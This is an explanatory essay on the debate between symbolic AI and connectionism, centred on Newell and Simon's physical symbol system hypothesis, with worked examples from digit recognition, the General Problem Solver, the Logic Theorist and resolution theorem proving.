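# Symbolic and connectionist AI: the Simon hypothesis and the brittleness of hand-designed symbols

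## Symbols, neural networks and the question between them

Symbolic AI and connectionism are two approaches to building intelligent machines. In symbolic AI, a program manipulates explicit symbols using explicit rules, and people usually write both. In connectionism, a network of simple units learns from examples by changing the strengths of the connections between units. Researchers have argued over the two approaches since the 1950s, as much about human thinking as about machines.

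Herbert Simon and Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University made the boldest claim on the symbolic side, that anything generally intelligent works by building and changing structures made of symbols. They spent decades writing problem-solving programs and studying how people solve the same problems. Newell and Simon (1975) named their claim the physical symbol system hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their joint Turing Award lecture. The shorter name, "the Simon hypothesis", is slightly unfair to Newell. Simon did restate the claim under his own name in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, in a passage that the online introduction *The Physical Symbol System* quotes.

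Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the same award for 2018 for their work on neural networks, are among the researchers on the other side. Their paper *Deep Learning for AI* (2021) describes symbolic AI as hand-designed rules operating on hand-designed symbolic expressions, meaning that a person chose both and wrote them down. It describes their own approach as treating learning representations from data as the essence of intelligence. A learned representation is the internal coding of an input that a network develops through training.

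### Symbols, structures and rules

A symbol is a physical pattern that a system uses to stand for something else and can combine with other such patterns. It can be ink on paper or a few bits in a computer's memory. Several symbols in a definite arrangement form a symbol structure, such as the equation 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. Its symbols are the numerals, the letter X, the plus signs and the equals sign. Their order matters too, since swapping the 3 and the 15 keeps the same symbols but changes the solution from 4 to −4.

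A rule turns one structure into another. In school algebra, one rule allows subtracting the same quantity from both sides of an equation, and another allows dividing both sides by the same nonzero number. Newell and Simon work through the general case, AX + B = CX + D. The goal of their procedure is a line of the form "X = some number". With the numbers above, the equation has an unwanted 2X on the right, so the procedure subtracts 2X from both sides, which gives 3X + 3 = 15. It then removes the unwanted 3 on the left by subtracting 3 from both sides, which gives 3X = 12, and divides both sides by 3 to get X = 4.

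Two kinds of information guide these steps. The first is which changes preserve the solution, and this is the same for all equations of this type. The second is how the current expression still differs from the goal, which changes at each line. A program could instead try one number after another until the two sides were equal, but Newell and Simon would not call that an intelligent way to generate answers. The rules depend only on the form of the expressions, so they work equally well whether X is a price or a length.

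Symbols need not be mathematical. In *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, the philosopher Chalmers (1992) gives the example of a circus, which a LISP program might represent as a list: 23 performers, an elephant called Clyde, a location in the big top. The symbol ELEPHANT is an arbitrary label, and the program would run exactly the same way if the programmer had typed APPLE throughout. The label's connection with elephants has to come from elsewhere. In Bengio, LeCun and Hinton's account of the symbolic approach, it comes from the label's relations to other symbols.

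### Units, weights and training

A neural network is built from units that each do one small calculation. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. The simplest kind is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s and 1960s. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

The textbook chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, from Neural Networks and Deep Learning, gives the example of a unit that decides whether to go to a cheese festival. It has three yes-or-no inputs: whether the weather is good, whether a partner will come along, and whether the festival is near public transport. Suppose the weather has a weight of 6, the other inputs have weights of 2 each, and the threshold is 5. In good weather the sum is at least 6, so the answer is yes. In bad weather it is at most 4, so the answer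 is no. Lowering the threshold to 3, with no other change, makes the unit also answer yes in bad weather if a partner will come along and the festival is near public transport.

For training, the sudden jump at the threshold is a nuisance. A tiny change in a weight may do nothing, or it may flip the output from 0 to 1 and upset every later unit that depends on it. The textbook therefore replaces the jump with a smooth curve, the sigmoid function:

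σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the weighted sum minus the threshold. The output is about 0.02 when z is −4, 0.5 when z is 0, and about 0.98 when z is 4, so the unit still behaves much like a perceptron except near the threshold. Such a step or curve is called a nonlinearity, and other curves work as well as the sigmoid. Some nonlinearity is essential because stacking units that only computed weighted sums would gain nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

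A network consists of stacked layers of units, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

Training sets the weights. It starts from random values and a collection of labelled examples, meaning inputs paired with the right answers. For each example one takes the difference between what the network put out and what it should have put out, squares it, and averages over the examples to get a single measure of error, C. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the rate at which C would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

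w → w − η · ∂C/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. Repeating it many times usually brings the error down, though with no guarantee of reaching the lowest possible value. One might ask why the procedure does not simply maximise the number of correct answers. The reason is that a small change in a weight mostly leaves that number where it was, and so gives no hint of which way to go. In practice programs estimate the direction from a small random batch of examples, perhaps ten out of 60,000, because a rough estimate that takes a fraction of the time is good enough.

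### Telling a 3 from an 8

Suppose a machine has to decide whether a scanned image shows a handwritten 3 or 8. Someone writing rules for this might begin with loops. An 8 has two closed loops, one above the other, while a 3 is open on the left. The machine would therefore answer 8 if it found a closed loop in the lower half of the image, and 3 otherwise.

But the scanner delivers only a grid of dark and light dots, so somebody has to write the procedure that finds the loops. Mong and Suen (1983) built a complete digit reader of this sort at Concordia University in Montreal and described it in *Computer Recognition of Handprinted Characters Based on Syntactic and Semantic Analysis*. Their program first thins the character to a skeleton one dot wide. It marks the points where a line ends, turns a corner or meets another line, and joins them with straight segments, each in one of eight directions.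 Then it follows the segments and starts a new part of the character wherever the path reverses its direction of turning, for example from clockwise to counterclockwise. The result is a short list of loops, hollows and edges, with details such as where a loop sits and how deep or open a hollow is. This list is a symbol structure in the full sense, and the rules for naming the digit can work on it much as the rules of algebra work on an equation.

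The program recognised 99.15% of 6,000 numerals and misread only 0.05%. Those numerals came from just 30 people, however, and handwriting is difficult because it varies so much from one person to the next. Some people leave the lower loop of an 8 slightly open, and others curl the tail of a 3 until it touches the middle. The rule then needs a clause about how wide a gap still counts as closed, and the right width may depend on the size of the digit or the thickness of the pen. According to Neural Networks and Deep Learning, anyone who tries to make such rules precise soon gets lost in "a morass of exceptions and caveats and special cases". A program whose rules miss a case can fail on it without any sign of trouble, a weakness called brittleness.

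The textbook's own solution starts with MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and labelled with the correct digit. Of the 250 people who wrote these digits, half were US Census Bureau employees and half were high school students. The 10,000 test images come from 250 other people, so a network cannot do well on the test just by fitting the habits of the writers in the training set.

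The network has 784 inputs, one for the greyness of each dot, a hidden layer of, for example, 15 units, and ten output units, one per digit. That makes 11,910 weights, all random at the start. When the input is an image of a 3, the unit for 3 should output 1 and the rest 0. If the unit for 3 gives 0.4 and the unit for 8 gives 0.7, their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.49, and training adjusts the weights throughout the network so that the next time the first output is a little higher and the second a little lower. Other images change the weights in other ways. After many rounds, the textbook's 74-line program classifies over 96% of digits correctly, and refinements later in the book raise that above 99%.

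No one programmed the concept of a loop into this network. Its hidden units may learn to respond to pieces of digits, such as an arc at the upper left. The textbook uses this account to explain why such a network could work, but cautions that the network need not work this way.

People therefore contribute different things to the two systems. Mong and Suen supplied the list of parts worth looking for, the procedure for finding them and a description of each digit in terms of those parts. The textbook's author supplied labelled images, a measure of error, a training procedure and the layout of the network. The layout is itself a design decision. Four output units could encode ten digits, since four yes-or-no answers allow sixteen combinations, but trials showed that a network with ten learns better. People design a good deal of both systems, but they don't write descriptions of the digits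 for the neural network.

The two methods can also be combined. Gupta, Nagendraprasad and colleagues (1993), in *An Integrated Architecture for Recognition of Totally Unconstrained Handwritten Numerals*, built a system at MIT around a trained neural network to read the amounts on bank checks. Before a digit reached the network, hand-coded procedures gave its strokes a uniform thickness and straightened its slant, because training on every possible slant seemed impractical. The network tended to confuse 3 with 8, giving high outputs for both. When that happened, a hand-coded module applied the rule a person would have started with and looked for a loop in the lower half of the digit's skeleton.

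Without such modules, the system recognised 89.6% of about 1,900 digits from checks. With them, it recognised 377 out of 400, or about 94%, but these came from a different batch, and Gupta and colleagues concede that this second test may have been too small to be statistically significant. They still thought much of the dispute between the two camps irrelevant, since an engineer can use both approaches. That seems right for reading checks, but it leaves open Newell and Simon's question of what intelligence requires.

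### Needing symbols and designing them

Whether intelligence needs symbol structures is a separate question from whether people must design them. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe symbolic AI as hand-designed rules applied to hand-designed expressions, which is fair to most of the programs people wrote but combines the two questions. The success of trained networks on handwriting is good evidence that people need not design the description of a digit, but it does not show that a machine can be generally intelligent without symbol structures.

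Newell and Simon define a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols, structures built from them, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those structures. The definition does not specify who chooses the symbols, so a machine that learned its own symbols through training would qualify, provided it combined and changed them in the required way. One can therefore hold that intelligence needs symbol structures while denying that people must design them.

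Handwriting is a limited test of a claim about general intelligence. Newell and Simon admitted in 1975 that programs for complex perceptual tasks, such as recognising scenes or speech, were far below human level. They attributed part of the gap to the special parallel machinery of the human eye and ear, and did not see the gap as a reason to give up the hypothesis.

A machine built from units and weights may or may not use symbols. The Noema essay *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* points out that such units can be wired to carry out logic directly, as Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recognised in 1943. For example, a perceptron can have two inputs, each with weight −2, and a threshold of −3. If both inputs are 1, the sum is −4, which is below the threshold, so the output is 0. Otherwise the sum is at least −2 and the output is 1. This is the logical operation "not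 both", from which one can build any digital circuit, including a computer that runs a symbolic program. Rosenblatt, and later David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland, made the stronger proposal that networks were an alternative to symbol manipulation.

Whether a given network is such an alternative depends on what counts as a symbol. If any 0 or 1 in a computer's memory counts, then every program manipulates symbols, including neural networks, and we learn very little from the hypothesis. Chalmers avoids this by distinguishing symbols from the bits that encode them. In a LISP program, the bits that encode ELEPHANT always move together as a block, and any other block would work as well, so the useful description of the program is in terms of ELEPHANT, not bits. In a typical connectionist network, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units. No unit represents anything on its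 own, but each has its own effect on what happens next, so the network stops working properly if the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" are swapped.

Chalmers concludes that connectionism rejects the Simon hypothesis, but this depends on his reading of a symbol as atomic, with no parts that matter. Newell and Simon speak only of "physical patterns", which might seem to include patterns of activity. They also require that a symbol be free to designate any expression, though, and the patterns Chalmers describes do not look free in that way. Chalmers adds that a network merely implements a symbol system if a complete account of what it does can be given at a higher level, in terms of symbols. Its units and weights would then matter no more than the bits that encode ELEPHANT. One can find out whether a trained network meets this condition only by examining it.

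## The hypothesis Newell and Simon put forward, 1955 to 1976

When Newell and Simon gave their Turing Award lecture in October 1975, they had been writing symbol-processing programs for twenty years. The printed version of March 1976 became the standard statement of the hypothesis, although they thought the underlying idea had already taken that form by the mid-1950s. They knew of no way to prove it by logic alone and regarded it as something they had learned from building machines, much as biologists learned from microscopes that living things consist of cells.

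### What the hypothesis claims

Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". Nearly all the hypothesis's content is in the definitions of its terms.

The definition involves symbol structures, which the lecture also calls expressions, the processes that work on them, designation, and interpretation. An expression designates an object if a system that has the expression can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The object may be inside or outside the machine. A memory address designates the contents of that part of memory because a program with the address can read or overwrite them. A robot's symbol for a door designates the door if the robot can use the symbol to open it, or to act differently when it is shut. The programmer's intentions don't matter under this definition, so the word ELEPHANT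 does not designate elephants in a program that can neither affect them nor behave in ways that depend on them.

Interpretation is the special case where an expression designates a process that the system can carry out. A program might store "subtract 2X from both sides" as a list, edit it like any other list, and later execute it.

Newell and Simon add five further conditions, which they mention only briefly:

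1. A symbol may designate any expression whatsoever. This freedom belongs to single symbols only. What a complex expression designates depends on its symbols and their arrangement.
2. For every process the machine can perform, some expression designates it.
3. The machine can build any expression, and can alter any expression in any way at all.
4. An expression lasts until something explicitly changes or deletes it.
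5. The number of expressions the system can hold is essentially unbounded.

A general-purpose computer running LISP meets these conditions, if the fifth is read loosely. A thermostat does not, because although its metal strip bends with the temperature, the strip cannot stand for anything else, and the thermostat cannot combine its bends into larger expressions. Whether people meet the conditions is less obvious than it seems, since human memories fade without anyone deleting them.

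Newell and Simon use "necessary" to mean that any system showing general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They use "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system "can be organized further" to show general intelligence. This means that a suitable program exists for any large enough machine, not that every symbol system is already intelligent. General intelligent action has the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its own ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

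Newell and Simon call the hypothesis a law of qualitative structure, meaning a short general statement of what kind of thing a science should look for. Their examples include the cell doctrine, plate tectonics and the germ theory of disease. Germ theory is an awkward comparison because it allows exceptions. As they note, many diseases do not come from germs, and the theory is still accepted because it only points doctors towards a likely kind of cause. Their own hypothesis is that symbol structures are necessary for general intelligence, so a single generally intelligent machine without them would make it false as stated, even if it remained a good guide to most intelligent systems.

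### From logic to lists

Newell and Simon trace their notion of a symbol through several stages, and it took shape only near the end. The first stage was the effort of Gottlob Frege, and then of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, to put mathematics into formal logic. Logic became a game played with meaningless tokens according to rules about their form, and ignoring what the symbols meant led to progress.

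In the 1930s Alan Turing described a machine that could play such games. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a small fixed table of instructions. *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021) gives a version that adds 2 and 3. The tape starts as 11#111, where # is a blank. The head moves right past the first two 1s, writes a 1 over the blank, continues to the end of the string, and then goes back and erases the last 1. That leaves 11111, or 5. The machine has no concept of number, and nothing on its tape gives it access to anything else. Turing also showed that one universal machine can do the work of any other if its tape contains a description of that machine.

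The electronic computers that followed ENIAC in the mid-1940s made this practical. They had enough memory to hold their own programs, so a program became data that the machine could alter as well as run. This provided interpretation, but in Newell and Simon's account designation came only in 1956, with list processing, which they and their colleague Cliff Shaw developed in a series of programming languages called IPL.

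In list processing, an item on a list can be the address of another list. A program might store 5X + 3 as a list of three items: a plus sign, an address, and the number 3. The address leads to a second list, which holds a multiplication sign, 5 and X. To change 5X into 3X, the program follows the address and replaces one item, leaving the first list unchanged. To replace 5X with something much longer, it changes the address. Structures can therefore grow and change shape while the program runs. The address is a physical pattern that designates another structure. Colleagues kept asking Newell and Simon which list finally held the data, and found it strange that there were only symbols designating other structures. John McCarthy's LISP, of 1959 and 1960, turned lists into a formal system independent of any particular machine and equivalent in computing power to Turing machines.

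According to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), Newell and Simon explicitly stated that Turing had not inspired their AI work. One source of Newell's interest in problem solving was the mathematician George Pólya. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) recount in *The Research of Allen Newell* that Newell took every class Pólya taught, including one on the material in *How to Solve It*, Pólya's book about heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often, but not always, lead to a solution.

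### Solving problems by search

The lecture's companion claim, the heuristic search hypothesis, is that symbol systems solve problems by generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution.

On this view, having a problem means having a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. Newell and Simon use this to answer the question in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. A person can know how to recognise a thing without knowing how to produce it. For example, anyone who has learned chess can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that produces only winning moves.

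The difficulty is the number of candidates. If every structure leads to B new ones, then after D steps there are B × B × … × B of them, or B^D. For a few values of B this gives:

| Choices at each step (B) | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 81 | 729 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 30 | 900 | 810,000 | 729,000,000 |

A typical chess position has roughly thirty legal moves, so a computer 900 times as fast would look only two moves further ahead, counting each player's move separately. Considering fewer moves per position helps much more. With three plausible moves instead of thirty, the tree at depth four shrinks from 810,000 positions to 81. But at depth twelve it has grown to 531,441, so selectivity usually only postpones the combinatorial explosion. Strong human players seem to rely on selectivity. Newell and Simon report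 that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while chess programs of the time might explore a million. They conclude that search is fundamental to intelligent problem solving, but that the amount of search does not measure intelligence.

Newell and Simon's algebra example, AX + B = CX + D, is an extreme case of reducing search. Countless changes are legal at every line, such as adding 7 to both sides or doubling everything. Even a program that considered only ten of them at each step would face 1,000 possible sequences after three steps. A program that compares the current line with the goal tries just one sequence, the two subtractions and the division that lead to X = (D − B)/(A − C). (It needs a separate check for A = C, which would make the last step divide by zero.) At each step there is only one change that removes the difference it has found, so it has no alternatives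 to search. Finding a difference and then choosing an action that reduces it is called means-ends analysis.

Newell, Shaw and Simon made it the core of the General Problem Solver, or GPS, a program of about 1957 that separated the problem-solving method from the facts about any particular problem. People described the objects in a problem, the operators that could change them, and which operators were relevant to which differences. Given a goal such as transforming object *a* into object *b*, GPS compared the two, picked a difference and looked for an operator to reduce it. If that operator could not yet be applied to *a*, GPS set a subgoal of changing *a* into something the operator accepted. In the algebra case, suppose GPS first selected the coefficient in 5X + 3 = 2X + 15, and its division operator accepted only equations of the form pX = q. GPS would then set the subgoal of getting the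 equation into that form, which would lead to the two subtractions.

Reducing differences is not always enough. GPS also solved the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, in which three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where any missionaries are present. Halfway through, with four people across, two of them have to row back. A solver that never sent back more than the one person needed to row the boat would get stuck there. GPS needed to search among alternatives too, and Newell and Simon say that it combined means-ends analysis with a modified depth-first search, which pursues one line of attack in depth before trying others.

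If solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no system could do better than chance. Newell and Simon therefore argue that intelligence lies in detecting whatever pattern there is in where solutions occur and using it to decide what to try next.

### Programs, protocols and missing rivals

The evidence that symbol systems are sufficient consisted of programs. By 1975 there were scores, perhaps hundreds, first for puzzles, games and scheduling and later for language, vision and design. One of the first was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. Newell and Simon acknowledged that few programs worked at an expert level. The best-known exceptions were Arthur Samuel's checkers program and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules. In chess and some kinds of theorem proving, programs had reached the level of competent amateurs.

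This is good evidence that symbol manipulation can do a variety of things that require intelligence in people. It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, which concerns one system able to cope with any real situation. A hundred programs, each with its own representation written by its own programmers, are not such a system. GPS was the most direct attempt at one, and *Allen Newell*, a memorial tribute from the National Academies Press, credits it with setting the pattern for AI research for almost a decade. But the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) describes how, after those early programs, Newell worked more and more on the inflexibilities that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind.

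As evidence for necessity, Newell and Simon studied people, the one generally intelligent system they knew. They and their colleagues gave people problems and asked them to think aloud, then wrote programs meant to go through the same steps. Many of the basic mechanisms of GPS came from transcripts of this kind, known as protocols. After comparing the output of GPS with a protocol, Newell and Simon reported in 1961 that they had found "fragmentary evidence" that GPS was a rather good first approximation to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a severe critic of the field, quotes this finding in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

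That caution was right. A protocol records only what a person can put into words, and the tasks were ones that people already do with symbols. People cannot describe how they recognise a face, for example. Even a perfect match would show only that people are symbol systems when they solve such problems. A different kind of machine might solve them another way, so evidence from one species gives little support to a claim about *any* intelligent system.

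Newell and Simon also supported their hypothesis by pointing to the lack of competitors. They considered behaviourism, which explains behaviour by learned responses to stimuli, and Gestalt theory, which explains it by the way the mind organises wholes. They said neither school of psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and neither was nearly as specific as a computer program. This was a fair criticism of both schools, but the comparison left out Rosenblatt's perceptrons, which were specific. Newell did dismiss neural networks in 1980, as one of several approaches whose results symbolic programs had far outstripped. That was true at the time, but it only compared progress so far, and the argument would hold only until a competing approach succeeded.

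Newell and Simon also conceded in the lecture that results were weak in perception, including for robots that had to move about in real space and time, and they pointed to a difficulty in chess, their favourite subject. A chess master recognises many patterns on the board and associates each with suitable actions. They estimated that master-level play requires about 50,000 such patterns. They thought that knowing a large number of patterns might be the key to behaving intelligently in a domain too irregular for a simple mathematical description.

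The hypothesis does not specify where those patterns should come from. A person writing down twenty every working day would need about ten years to cover one board game. A machine that learned them would be just as consistent with the hypothesis, provided it stored and used them as symbol structures. However, Newell and Simon described experience with systems so rich in patterns as "still extremely limited".

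Newell and Simon also had no theory of how a system finds a good representation. The right description can make a problem easy. The mutilated checkerboard, for example, is a tiling puzzle that takes an enormous search until one thinks about the colours of the squares. How a machine might discover such a description was "largely unexplored territory". This gap is large because the people who set up a problem in GPS had already decided what the objects and differences were, and so supplied some of the intelligence in the solution.

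### The forecasts of 1957 and 1958

Simon had been much less guarded in the early years. On 14 November 1957 he addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk appeared in print as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), with a note that the content was joint work. He told the audience that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that, within the same period, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements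 about them.

The following year Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the forecasts about mathematics and music, and added that "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be enough to supply the problem-solving power still needed. They had a chess program by then, but Dreyfus reports that it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and that no program could play even amateur chess in 1965. Dreyfus was looking for failures and wrote two years before the deadline, but the chess forecast had still not come true when the deadline passed. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match until 1997, thirty years late, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). It relied largely on very fast search, which the 1975 lecture had described as much less promising than it once seemed.

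The forecast about mathematics had not come true by 1965 either. A geometry program had proved that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around 300 AD, although one admirer had praised the program for finding a proof missed for two thousand years. The music forecast is harder to judge because Simon did not specify which critics the music had to satisfy. The psychology forecast did best. According to Newell and Simon, symbol-manipulation models dominated research on problem solving, concept learning and long-term memory by 1975. However, they were not neutral judges, and these areas did not make up most of psychology.

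I don't think this counts much against the hypothesis, because the forecasts were about the speed of progress and the hypothesis sets no dates. The forecasts do show that two well-informed people could badly misjudge the distance from a program that plays legal chess to one that plays well.

### What would refute it?

Newell and Simon insisted that their hypothesis was empirical and "could indeed be false". It is easier to see how one half of the hypothesis could be false than how the other could.

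Sufficiency is very hard to refute, because a failed program shows only that this program was the wrong one, and there is always another to try. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* also sets out a general argument that makes sufficiency look almost automatic. A physical symbol system is a universal computer, so given enough time and memory, it can simulate any process that a digital computer can. If the brain works by such a process, some symbol system can reproduce it. But Newell and Simon explicitly wanted to claim more. A symbol system that imitated a brain neuron by neuron would owe its intelligence to the network it imitated, and it might well be too slow to act in a real situation, as their definition of intelligence requires.

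The necessity claim is easier to refute, since a single machine with the scope of human intelligence but without symbols in the required sense would be enough. How easy depends on what counts as a symbol, and Simon later used the term very broadly. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, replied to researchers who held that quick, everyday dealings with the world do not rest on planning and internal representations. They argued that the systems built on this view were in fact symbolic. They even included ALVINN, Pomerleau's neural network that steered a vehicle from camera images. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, protested that forcing ALVINN into an "already bulging symbolist tent" had burst the seams of the hypothesis.

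The protest seems justified. If any internal signal that affects behaviour is a symbol, then every animal with nerves has symbols, and the claim that general intelligence requires them is true but empty. The 1976 definition of a physical symbol system is much stricter. It excludes a network that only turns each image into a steering direction, because such a network cannot create arbitrary expressions and has none that designate its own processes. The network is not a counterexample to the hypothesis, though, because steering a vehicle is far from general intelligence.

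The broad reading hides a further empirical claim, that symbols in Newell's sense include the symbols people use every day. In *Physical symbol systems* (1980), Newell pointed out that this is a hypothesis, because his notion of a symbol is internal to the theory of such systems. Clancey, answering Vera and Simon, rejected the hypothesis. He thought they had confused structures in the brain with the things people write, read and imagine. Someone who agrees with Clancey can accept that people use symbols all the time and still deny that thinking consists of processing them.

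Others have kept the hypothesis by changing it. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) proposes hybrid systems that combine symbols with numbers, and counts neural networks among them. It also drops the requirement that every symbol designate something. This classification is reasonable, but it means that a neural network can no longer refute the revised hypothesis.

Touretzky (1993), in *The Hearts of Symbols*, offers a more useful standard. He rejects the idea that any notion of symbol will do. For him, symbols are the things whose composition produces systematic, combinatorial representations, and they need not be fixed tokens like those of LISP. He cites a network of Jeffrey Elman's in which the pattern for a symbol varied with its context, so the symbol was a cluster of nearby states that nobody had designed. By this standard, a network that detects dogs has a symbol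 for a dog only if it can also combine whatever represents the dog with other such parts systematically, so that the same parts can make up "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs".

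## Theorem proving by symbol manipulation, 1956 to 1996

In 1955 Newell and Simon were planning a chess program with Cliff Shaw, but in October they decided to try geometry problems instead. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) recounts that they soon switched again, to symbolic logic, because geometry would have required them to simulate diagrams and visual perception.

Proving theorems in logic doesn't require perception. The loop of a handwritten 8 can be slightly open, but a formula either contains a negation sign or it doesn't. In propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words such as "not", "or" and "implies", every formula that is true in all cases also follows from a handful of axioms, so a program can't meet such a formula that the rules fail to cover. Anyone can easily check a finished proof line by line.

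### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Shaw and Simon's program, the Logic Theorist, worked on problems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program began with five axioms, including (p ∨ p) → p, where ∨ means "or" and → means "implies". It also had a definition of p → q as an abbreviation for ¬p ∨ q, where ¬ means "not".

Its simplest method was substitution. Theorem 2.01 is (p → ¬p) → ¬p, which says that a statement implying its own falsehood is false. Substituting ¬p for A in the axiom gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. By the definition, ¬p ∨ ¬p is the same as p → ¬p, which completes the proof.

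When substitution failed, the program worked backwards from the goal. It looked for a known theorem of the form "X implies the goal" and then tried to prove X. For example, theorem 2.55 is ¬p → ((p ∨ q) → q). Substituting p for A and (p ∨ q) → q for B in theorem 2.53, (A ∨ B) → (¬A → B), makes the right-hand side the goal. The program then only has to prove the left-hand side, p ∨ ((p ∨ q) → q), which is theorem 2.25. When David Moews ran a 1963 version of the program on theorem 2.55, it found this proof after generating three subproblems and trying four substitutions. In another method, chaining, the program proved p → r by finding a known theorem p → q and then trying to prove q → r.

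Working backwards keeps the search close to the goal. A program that worked forwards from the axioms could derive true formulas forever, since any formula can replace A.

Simon's wife, children and graduate students first acted out the program by hand. The JOHNNIAC computer at the RAND Corporation produced the first machine proof in August 1956. Newell, Shaw and Simon described the experiments in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957). The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*. For each theorem it could use all the earlier ones, including those it had failed to prove. For theorem 2.85, which comes after those 52, the program found a shorter and more direct proof than Whitehead and Russell's. Simon showed it to Russell, who "responded with delight". A working paper of January 1958 on the new proof lists the program, as "L. T.", ahead of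 Newell, Shaw and Simon as first author.

Moews and Shrager have made it possible to test these results. The original 1956 program had never run on a machine, and after Moews fixed its bugs it proved 40 of the 52 theorems. The 1963 version proved 33, not counting doubtful cases. The well-known figure of 38 therefore looks right. Newell and Simon had hoped for more in May 1956, because their hand simulations suggested that the program would prove the chapter's theorems.

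Newell, Shaw and Simon explained that their program could not possibly prove theorem 2.13, p ∨ ¬¬¬p, even though it differs from the earlier theorem p ∨ ¬p only by two extra negation signs. The program's methods for using the axioms were incomplete, although the axioms themselves are complete.

The truth of these 52 theorems was also easy to check with a truth table, since a formula with two letters has only four cases and one with three letters has eight. The Logic Theorist added a way of finding a *proof* by selective search, which Newell, Shaw and Simon cared about because they wanted a model of how people solve problems.

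### Resolution

Because of a bug, the 1956 code sometimes tried to replace a variable with an expression containing that variable, and then looped forever. Correctly matching two expressions that both contain variables requires unification, a procedure that finds the most general substitution that makes them identical. For example, it matches Parent(x, Bob) with Parent(Ann, y) by setting x to Ann and y to Bob. Jacques Herbrand had essentially described the procedure in his doctoral thesis, but Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965) made it central to theorem proving.

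John Alan Robinson argued that logicians had kept their rules simple so that human readers could see at a glance that each step was correct. Rules for a computer only have to be sound, meaning that they never lead from truth to falsehood, and a machine must be able to check whether a step follows them. Robinson therefore replaced the usual collection of small rules with one large one, resolution.

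Resolution works on clauses, which are lists of statements joined by "or". If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the rule cancels the two and joins the rest. From "A or B" and "not A or C" it derives "B or C", because C must be true if A is true, and B must be true if A is false. When the two statements contain variables, unification makes them match.

A resolution proof works by contradiction. Suppose that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cy's parent, and the task is to prove that Ann has a grandchild. One adds the denial of that conclusion to the facts:

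1. ¬Parent(x, y) ∨ ¬Parent(y, z) ∨ Grandparent(x, z)
2. Parent(Ann, Bob)
3. Parent(Bob, Cy)
4. ¬Grandparent(Ann, w)

Clause 1 is the ordinary rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, rewritten with "or". Clause 4 says that Ann is nobody's grandparent, since w can be anyone. The proof takes three steps:

- Clauses 1 and 4 match if x is Ann and z is w. Cancelling the grandparent statements leaves clause 5: ¬Parent(Ann, y) ∨ ¬Parent(y, w).
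- Clauses 5 and 2 match if y is Bob, which leaves clause 6: ¬Parent(Bob, w). In words, Bob has no children.
- Clauses 6 and 3 match if w is Cy, and nothing is left.

An empty clause is a contradiction, so the denial was false and Ann has a grandchild. The substitution of Cy for w also shows that the grandchild is Cy.

Robinson proved that this one rule is enough for first-order logic, the logic of individuals and their relations. If a set of clauses is contradictory, some series of resolution steps ends in the empty clause. One of his examples concerns an abstract multiplication that is associative and in which the equations x·a = b and a·y = b always have solutions. The task is to prove that there is an element e such that x·e = x for every x. Resolution proves this in three steps, each of which Robinson considered too large for a person to grasp in a single act of thought.

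Resolution works very differently from the Logic Theorist, which was treated as a model of human thinking. Bonacina (2022), in *Set of Support, Demodulation, Paramodulation*, observes that researchers often wanted natural-looking proofs but mostly discovered forms of reasoning unlike those of people. Resolution is therefore poor evidence about human minds, but the sufficiency half of the Simon hypothesis doesn't require a machine to think as people do.

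### Too many clauses

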